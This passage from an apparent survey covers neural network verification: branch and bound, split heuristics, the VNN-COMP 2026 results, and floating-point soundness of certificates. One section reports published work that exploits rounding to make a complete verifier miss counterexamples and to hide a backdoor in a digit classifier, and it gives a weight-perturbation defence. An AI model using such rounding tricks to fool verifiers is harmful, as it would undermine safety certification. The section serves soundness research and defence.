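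The measured gains below come from different networks and use different baselines, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Added size | Main cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP bounds on hidden units | none, and some triangles disappear | up to two LPs per unit | 201 images verified instead of DeepPoly's 160 (6 × 100 network) |
| LP bounds with the violated property | the property's constraints | two LPs per variable in each round | in the running example, proves y < 2.5 after one round |
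| Hull over a unit's inputs, in an LP | violated inequalities only | linear-time separation and repeated LPs | 429 images instead of the triangle LP's 201 (6 × 100 network) |
| Hull over a unit's inputs, in back-substitution | none, because it replaces upper lines | one more backward pass per iteration | 279 images instead of DeepPoly's 160 (6 × 100 network) |
| N groups of inputs | N variables per unit | larger LPs, plus 2N LPs per unit for tighter bounds | 25% more problems solved in an hour than with big-M |
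| k units together | the inequalities of each group's hull | hulls of 2^k pieces | 35 of 100 images instead of 20 |
| Cuts that link phases | δ for each unit, plus the cuts | finding the cuts with a MILP solver | in the example with biases of −1.5, lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | a matrix of products | hours per image in one test | 86% of images certified instead of 12% |

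## Splitting on the phases of units to settle what is left open

A verifier can fail to prove a true property even after tightening its relaxation. Branch and bound settles such cases by splitting on an undetermined unit and solving one relaxed problem for each of its phases. If the bound for a phase rules out a violation, the verifier discards that phase. Otherwise it splits again on another unit. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are versions of this method. A MILP solver given the big-M encoding also works this way, splitting on the 0–1 variables.

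### Five LPs for one property

Suppose the verifier must prove that y stays below 2.5 in the running example. When it splits on a unit, it replaces that unit's triangle with s ≤ 0 and z = 0 in one branch, and with s ≥ 0 and z = s in the other.

| Problem | LP's maximum | What the verifier does next |
|---|---|---|
| No phase fixed | 3 | splits on s1 |
| s1 ≤ 0 | 2 | discards the branch |
| s1 ≥ 0 | 3 | splits on s2 |
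| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≤ 0 | 2 | discards the branch |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0 | 2 | discards the branch |

With s1 ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = z2 ≤ (s2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2. With s1 ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x1 + x2, but the second still has its triangle, which gives

y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3

The LP reaches 3 at (1, 1), with the same spurious value z2 = 1 as before. After the first split, the bound for the whole square is therefore still 3, the larger of 2 and 3, although one half is already settled. Splitting the other half on s2 gives y = x1 + x2 in one branch and y = 2·x1 in the other, and neither exceeds 2. Every branch is now settled, so the property holds.

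In general, the verifier repeats these steps:

1. Pick an open branch, often the one with the highest upper bound.
2. Choose an undetermined unit and create a branch for each phase.
3. Bound the violation in each new branch, and discard the branch if the bound rules out a violation or the constraints have no solution.
4. Run the real network on the input that the relaxed problem returned, and stop if it is a counterexample.

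To find the exact maximum, the verifier compares each bound with the largest network output found so far instead of a fixed threshold. Here, the network returns 2 at (1, 1) and no branch allows a larger output, so the same five LPs also prove that the maximum is 2.

### Why the search ends with the right answer

Every input belongs to at least one of the two branches, because the chosen unit's pre-activation s is either at least 0 or at most 0. An input with s = 0 belongs to both, which does no harm. Each branch's LP admits every actual run of the network that matches the phases fixed so far, so its maximum is a valid upper bound for those runs. If the verifier discards every branch, no counterexample exists.

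The search also has to end, because each split fixes one more unit. With n undetermined units, no path has more than n splits, and the tree has at most 2^(n+1) − 1 problems. For the running example this limit is seven, and the search needed five. Once every phase is fixed, no triangles remain and the LP is exact. Its solution is a real run of the network, so the branch either contains a counterexample or can be discarded. In exact arithmetic, the method is therefore sound and complete.

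The proof requires an exact answer once all phases are fixed, and interval arithmetic does not provide one. With both units active, its bound on y is still 4, so the verifier could not discard this branch and would have no unit left to split.

Most searches end long before they fix every phase, partly because one split can determine other units. Suppose a second hidden layer had a unit with pre-activation y − 2.5. The first LP's bound of 3 on y leaves that unit undetermined. But in the branch s1 ≤ 0, y is at most 2, so the unit is inactive and needs no split there.

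### Planet's experiment

When the LP has no solution for the phases chosen so far in this search, Planet looks for a small subset of those phases that is already contradictory, and its satisfiability solver never tries that subset again.

To find the subset, Planet allows the LP to violate each fixed phase and minimises the total violation. It then enforces the phase with the largest violation and repeats this until the LP becomes infeasible. Suppose Planet is searching for y ≥ 2.5 in the running example and has chosen s2 ≥ 0 and s1 ≤ 0. The solution with the smallest total violation violates only s1 ≤ 0, and enforcing that phase makes the LP infeasible. Planet therefore records that the first unit must be active, whatever the phase of the second unit.

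Ehlers tested Planet in 2017 on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, a layer of 40 linear units, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLUs, including the two output units. For each of 100 situations, he searched for the largest change to the inputs that could not alter the prediction. He halved the range of possible changes until he knew the answer to within 0.002, which produced 500 verification problems.

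Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, and Yices, a satisfiability solver that also handles arithmetic, were too slow for practical use on these problems until Ehlers added the triangle constraints and similar constraints for the max-pooling units. Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet in most cases, while Yices was still slower. The comparison is uneven because Yices computes in exact arithmetic and Planet uses a slower LP solver than Gurobi's. Still, Gurobi's result suggests that the relaxation mattered more than Planet's specialised search.

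In his second experiment, Ehlers searched for an image that a small digit classifier scores as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. The solving time depended heavily on the margin. Planet found an image for a margin of 20 in under five minutes and one for a margin of 30 in 33 minutes. It also proved in less than five minutes that no image reaches a margin of 50. For a margin of 35, it had no answer after four hours. Margins near the true maximum are hard because the relaxed bound stays above them in many branches, while images that reach them, if any exist, are rare.

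### Fewer branches or faster ones

A tighter relaxation lets the verifier discard branches earlier. In the running example, the hull inequalities z1 ≤ 1 + x2 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2 would make splitting unnecessary. But finding tighter constraints or bounds takes time, and the verifier may have to do it again in every branch.

Bunel and colleagues measured this trade-off on ACAS Xu. Their three methods, BaBSB, BaB and reluBaB, use LPs to recompute the bounds of the hidden units in every branch.

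| Method | What it splits | Average time per branch |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | input ranges | 1.81 s |
| BaB | input ranges | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | phases | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | phases | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | phases, through a MILP solver | 0.017 s |
| Planet | phases | 0.0015 s |

Both reluBaB and Planet split on phases and use triangle relaxations. reluBaB took over a thousand times as long per branch as Planet but solved considerably more problems, perhaps partly because its LP solver is faster. BaBSB did best, solving 98.4% of the problems within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours.

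On larger networks, MIPplanet did better than reluBaB instead. Bunel and colleagues selected digit-classifier problems that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, and reluBaB solved none of them in that time. A single LP took 0.17 seconds on a network with 1,226 ReLUs, so recomputing the bounds of many hidden units in every branch was too slow. Their BaBSR method solves one LP per branch and uses faster, looser bounds for the hidden units. It examined more branches but did better than MIPplanet on most of these problems.

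### How β-CROWN enforces a phase without an LP solver

Back-substitution does not enforce the phase constraints that a split adds. When both units in the running example are active, it therefore gives a lower bound of only −2 on y = 2·x1, while the LP gives a lower bound of 0.

β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each fixed phase. Wherever s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0, subtracting β1·s1 and β2·s2 from y cannot increase it, so

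y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

With both multipliers at 0, the lower bound over the square is −2. With both at ½, the right side is x1 and the bound is −1. With both at 1, everything cancels and the bound is 0, the same as the LP's.

The method works the same way for units in deeper layers. During back-substitution, the verifier adds the term for each fixed phase when it reaches that unit, then continues towards the inputs. For an inactive unit, s is at most 0, so the term has the opposite sign. An upper bound reverses the signs in both cases.

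These are dual multipliers, like the slopes in α-CROWN, so the verifier can optimise both together by gradient steps. With l and u fixed, the best choice of both gives the same bound as the LP that includes the phase constraints.

Such methods run on a GPU, and Zhang and colleagues say they are two to three orders of magnitude faster than an off-the-shelf solver, especially on large networks. Their verifier continues this search on the GPU while a MILP solver finds cuts on the CPU.

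### Choosing the unit to split

The order of the splits does not affect the final answer, but it can greatly change the size of the tree. BaBSR estimates how much each split would lower the bound, using numbers from a single backward pass. Suppose a unit has bias b, and its output z has coefficient c > 0 in the expression for the upper bound. Let h = −lu/(u − l) be the greatest height of its triangle above the ReLU. Fixing the phase removes the term c·h from the bound and changes the contribution of the bias, so the estimated improvements are

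- inactive branch: c·(h + b·u/(u − l))
- active branch: c·(h + b·l/(u − l))

The score is the size of the smaller value, and BaBSR splits on the unit with the highest score.

The estimate ignores how a split affects other units. This makes it unreliable when units in the same layer have similar weights, because fixing the phase of one then also restricts the others. On small networks that Bunel and colleagues built with such weights, BaBSR was among the worst of the methods that split on phases, and MIPplanet was the best.

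A slower alternative is to try several splits and compare the bounds they actually give. FSB, a widely used rule, works this way.

#### Using the spurious solution as a guide

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) describe DRG-BaB, a method that measures the relaxation's error at the input where back-substitution gives its worst bound. For each unit, it multiplies the gap between the upper line and the real ReLU at that input by the size of the unit's coefficient. It counts only units for which the bound uses the upper line, because optimising the slopes can already reduce errors from the lower lines.

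In the running example, the bound is highest at x1 = 1 for any x2. If the method picks (1, −1), then s1 = 0 and s2 = 2. The upper line is 1 too high for the first unit and exact for the second, so the method splits on the first. In the branch s1 ≥ 0, the bound is highest at (1, 1), where the upper line is 1 too high for the second unit, so the method splits on that unit next.

The paper's example compares a unit A, with bounds −2 and 18, with a unit B, with bounds −4 and 4. At the spurious solution, A's gap is 1 and B's is 2, so splitting on B is better even though A has the wider range. The example counts against choosing the widest unit, but not against BaBSR. With equal coefficients and no biases, BaBSR scores A at 1.8 and B at 2, so it would also choose B.

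The measured results are mixed. The table gives the average number of branches, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

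On average, DRG-BaB was faster than BaBSR on two of the four networks and slower on the other two. On the wide network, it was at least as fast on 93% of the problems, but a few hard problems produced very large trees. FSB needed the fewest branches on every network and had the lowest average time on all but the deep one.

When Li and colleagues replaced the coefficients from back-substitution with gradients of the real network, the average number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to 310,939. One reason is that the gradient for an inactive unit is zero, even if its relaxation loosens the bound.

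### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also split the input box, usually by halving the range of one input. BaBSB chooses the input whose split most improves a quickly computed bound. This works well on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but Bunel and colleagues found it ineffective on digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs.

Halving ranges may also never finish. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows this with a network for max(x1, x2), like the one discussed earlier, on inputs between 0 and 1. On a box with sides of length r at the corner (1, 1), the triangle's bound is r/2 too high, so no number of halvings proves that the output never exceeds 1. Splitting on the phase gives x1 ≥ x2 in one branch and x1 ≤ x2 in the other. The output is x1 in the first branch and x2 in the second, so both have an exact bound of 1.

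Their tool, DCut, therefore cuts the input region along slanted lines or planes chosen to fix a unit's phase. In deeper layers, s is not a linear function of the inputs, but back-substitution supplies a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for it. DCut makes up to three branches:

- The lower bound is at least 0, so the unit is active.
- The upper bound is at most 0, so the unit is inactive.
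- The lower bound is at most 0 and the upper bound at least 0, so the unit may remain undetermined.

Because of the third branch, the search may not end. DCut still needs an LP solver, but its LPs contain only the network's inputs and the cuts made so far. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that halves input ranges. Each of DCut's splits takes more work, however, so the saving in time may not be proportional.

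### The 2026 verification competition

At the annual VNN-COMP competition, the organisers run each tool on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools from eleven teams. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. α,β-CROWN also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to its team's slides for *Clip-and-Verify*.

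The winner combines optimised slopes, β multipliers, cuts and branch and bound on a GPU. For smaller networks, it still uses a MILP encoding, with bounds from α-CROWN. Vibecheck is new and also combines several of these techniques. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100, and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so tools that enter more benchmarks have an advantage. This may partly explain why SuperSimple, which entered all of them, came ninth. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem.

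The competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The table shows the range of sizes. It counts weights and biases as parameters, and includes only the inputs that can vary.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
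| TinyImageNet | classifying photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | generating images | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition, not the sizes that the tools can reliably verify. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks can have 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can split the input region. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests verifiers on networks with only 100 to 35,000 parameters.

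## Checking a certificate against rounding error

The proofs that an LP's maximum is an upper bound and that branch and bound ends with the right answer both assume exact arithmetic. Most verifiers instead use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of digits, about 16 decimal digits in the common 64-bit format. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. Adding 2,020 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0 instead of 2,020, because the sum rounds back to 10^20. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer.

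### How rounding gets into a proof

Rounding can make the interval [l, u] slightly too narrow. Suppose a unit computes s = 0.1·x1 + 0.7·x2 for inputs between −1 and 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.7 gives about 0.79999999999999993, which is 3 × 10^−17 less than the exact sum of the two stored weights. A triangle that uses this value as u excludes the input (1, 1), just as an M that is too small would. If the unit also had a bias equal to minus the computed sum, the computed u would be 0, and the verifier would treat the unit as always inactive. Its real output could still reach 3 × 10^−17, which is harmless unless later layers multiply it by huge weights.

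LP solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance, such as 10^−6. In the running example, a solver might return x1 = 1.0000005 and y = 2.000001, which would make the true property y ≤ 2 appear false. Underestimating the maximum is more dangerous. A solver stops once any remaining improvement seems negligible, so it could report a maximum of 1.999999 when both units are active. The verifier would then certify that y < 2, which is false at (1, 1).

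MILP solvers similarly accept values that are within a small tolerance of a whole number. If a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0 and M is 1,000,000, the constraint z ≤ Mδ lets an "inactive" unit output up to 10. Replacing M with the unit's own bound, u = 2, lowers that limit to 0.00002. Like a relaxation, this error only adds candidates, so it cannot make the verifier certify a false property.

Even a perfect proof may not cover the deployed network, because that network also rounds its computations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing the same convolutional layers on CPUs and GPUs and got slightly different results. Changing a single pixel by less than 10^−6 also made the scores fluctuate irregularly, although no ReLU changed phase.

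### Documented failures

Zombori and colleagues designed a small network to exploit the order of addition. One of its units adds 1 to two huge numbers that cancel. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds in a different order loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. They tested MIPVerify with three MILP solvers and 8,500 parameter settings. MIPVerify reported every time that no counterexample existed, although one did.

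They then used this unit as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier, so that a small change to one corner pixel makes the network misclassify the digit. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images had a counterexample, the same as for the original network, although all of them had one.

As a defence, they suggest randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its value, which did not affect the classifier's accuracy. This permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. In a perturbed copy where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the images. They offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that others are possible.

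Jia and Rinard found misclassified inputs without tampering with the weights. They took images that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until it was only just certifiable. Then they searched the permitted region for an input that the deployed network misclassifies. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, each pairing one image with one of the five implementations. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. Because they used images at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, these results do not measure how often the problem affects ordinary images.

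A loose relaxation gives some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify such borderline cases. This protection disappears if an attacker can choose the network. Jia and Rinard built one that CROWN certified as robust, then found counterexamples for all five implementations.

#### Benchmarks with known answers

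When a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the error is hard to detect without a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. This gave them 206 counterexamples that strong attacks did not find. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou each certified some of the properties that these counterexamples disprove.

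The known causes were programming errors rather than rounding. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library that handled some average-pooling layers incorrectly. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. No verifier made a false claim on the ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which had 137 of the hidden counterexamples.

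The verification competition adopted a version of this benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Ladner and colleagues include missing counterexamples in these counts, and Agate's developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The counts therefore don't measure how often tools certified false properties.

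The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small errors in meeting the input and output conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" to it. Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly within the specified region. If the output meets the violation condition only to within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot count as evidence against another tool's proof.

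### Rounding bounds outward

A verifier can make its bounds safe by rounding up at every step when it computes an upper bound and rounding down at every step when it computes a lower bound. In the earlier example, rounding up gives 0.1 + 0.7 ≤ 0.80000000000000005, so the triangle includes the input (1, 1).

The triangle's upper edge needs the same care, because its coefficients are rounded too. For l = −1 and u = 2, the exact edge is z ≤ (2/3)s + 2/3. Rounding both coefficients to 0.666 gives a limit of 1.998 at s = 2, which excludes the correct output of 2. The verifier can instead keep the rounded slope and recompute the constant:

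1. At s = −1, the line must be at least 0, so the constant must be at least 0.666.
2. At s = 2, it must be at least 2, so the constant must be at least 2 − 1.332 = 0.668.
3. The larger value gives z ≤ 0.666s + 0.668.

Since the ReLU is convex, a line that is high enough at both ends is high enough everywhere between them.

Jia and Rinard note that some bound-propagation verifiers already account for rounding in this way, but most do not. In the 2026 competition report, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool only on CPUs.

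### A safe bound from approximate multipliers

Outward rounding cannot easily correct the answer of an LP solver, because the user does not control the solver's internal calculations. But the verifier can recompute a safe bound from the solver's dual multipliers. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid inequality, even if rounding has made them slightly wrong. The only difficulty is that the variables no longer cancel exactly, so the verifier has to bound what is left over:

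1. Replace any negative multipliers with 0.
2. Multiply the constraints by their multipliers and add them.
3. Subtract the left side of this sum from the objective to get the leftover terms.
4. Find the largest value of each leftover term over its variable's range.
5. Add these values to the right side of the sum.

In the earlier matrix notation, the leftover coefficients are r = c − Aᵀλ, and

cᵀv ≤ λᵀb + (sum of the largest values of rj·vj)

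The earlier certificate for y ≤ 3 used multipliers of 1 for both upper edges and for x1 ≤ 1. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 for all three. The sum is then

0.999·z1 + 0.999·z2 ≤ 2.997

The leftover terms are 0.001·z1 + 0.001·z2. Since z1 and z2 are at most 2, these terms add at most 0.004 to 2.997, so the safe bound is y ≤ 3.001. Ignoring them would give y ≤ 2.997, which is wrong because the LP can reach 3. The error in the multipliers makes the safe bound slightly looser but not invalid.

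The verifier must still round upward in steps 2 to 5 or use exact fractions. Every variable with a leftover term also needs a finite, valid range, which outward-rounded interval arithmetic can provide.

The same calculation works for infeasibility. Adding the constraint y ≥ 3.5 with a multiplier of 1 changes the sum to −0.001·z1 − 0.001·z2 ≤ −0.503. The left side is at least −0.004, so the rounding error does not remove the contradiction. If the added constraint were y ≥ 3.0005, the safe bound of 3.001 would be too loose to prove infeasibility, and the verifier would need more accurate multipliers.

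### Checking a Farkas certificate in exact fractions

A checker can avoid rounding by using rational arithmetic, which stores every number as a ratio of two integers. The network's weights convert exactly, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

Gokavarapu's checker for Farkas certificates works this way and requires every variable to cancel exactly. Multipliers taken directly from a floating-point solver will often fail this test. One remedy is to cancel the leftover terms as above, by giving small multipliers to the variables' range constraints. In the example with multipliers of 0.999, adding 0.001 times z1 ≤ 2 and 0.001 times z2 ≤ 2 gives an exact certificate for y ≤ 3.001.

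Another remedy uses the solver's answer only to identify which constraints matter. The verifier then uses exact fractions to solve the cancellation equations for those constraints. In the running example, this recovers multipliers of exactly 1 and the bound y ≤ 3. If the solver chose the wrong constraints, the equations may have no solution or give a negative multiplier. In either case, the checker rejects the result.

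The verifier can also rescale a certificate to avoid fractions. Multiplying a Farkas certificate by any positive number leaves it valid. If a certificate proves a bound, the verifier must scale the bound too. For example, doubling the multipliers that prove y ≤ 3 gives a proof of 2y ≤ 6.

### One certificate for every leaf

Branch and bound needs a certificate for each discarded branch, because each branch has its own LP. When Marabou produces a proof, it therefore records a proof tree in which each internal node is a split on a ReLU's phase and each leaf has multipliers that prove its branch infeasible.

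The earlier search for y ≥ 2.5 used two splits and ended in three leaves. Each leaf's certificate adds the constraints in the table to −z1 − z2 ≤ −2.5.

| Leaf | Constraints and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| s1 ≤ 0 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1, ½ times x1 ≤ 1, ½ times −x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≤ 0 | z1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0 | z1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0, z2 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0, 2 times x1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

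The checker confirms the three sums. It also confirms that each split covers both phases and that each leaf uses only the phases on its own path. Otherwise, the proof could omit a branch that contains a counterexample.

Marabou builds the tree during the search. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the verifier adds nodes at every split and stores new multipliers whenever it derives a lemma or proves a branch infeasible. Nodes also store proofs of the tighter bounds that the search derived there, as described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

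*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* tested the method on 113 queries for which Marabou had reported that no counterexample exists. The checker rejected the multipliers for 77 leaves in total, probably because of numerical instability. Each rejection leaves part of the proof open until the verifier solves that leaf again more accurately, but it does not mean that a counterexample exists. The proofs also do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before proof production begins, so an error there could go unnoticed.

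The checker also needs to be verified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. The Imandra project instead wrote a separate checker in a language that supports exact arithmetic and formal proofs about programs. This is practical because a checker is much simpler than a verifier.

### What checked proofs cost

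Checking one leaf is quick, but a search can have many leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units. Storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

Gokavarapu's limit of d + 1 multipliers helps keep each leaf small. For the ACAS Xu LP with 610 variables, the limit is 611 multipliers per leaf, or about 6 million for 10,000 leaves. Proofs of tightened bounds add to this total, and exact fractions may need many more digits than floating-point numbers. Producing proofs also restricts the verifier, since Marabou's proof mode supports only some of its features.

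Solving the whole MILP exactly would avoid repairing multipliers afterwards, but Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow. The verifier would also have to compute every bound and constraint exactly before calling the solver. Jia and Rinard consider a MILP solver with outward rounding more practical.

Neither approach covers a deployed network that rounds differently from the model. A safety margin can cover this case, but only if the implementation's error has a proven bound. In the running example, an exact proof of y ≤ 2 and a proven error of at most 0.001 would ensure that the deployed output stays below 2.5. Verifying a slightly larger input region does not guarantee this. The error bound must also match the software and hardware in use, since a faster convolution method or a less precise chip can invalidate it.

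Another option is to restrict the network's numbers to a grid. If activations are multiples of 0.01, weights are multiples of 0.1, and biases are multiples of 0.001, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.001. An implementation with an error below 0.0005 can then recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. Jia and Rinard suggest this approach but note that researchers have studied training and verification much less for such networks than for unrestricted ones.

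As of 2026, the verification competition does not require proofs. α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 properties as proven in the main track, using 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal.
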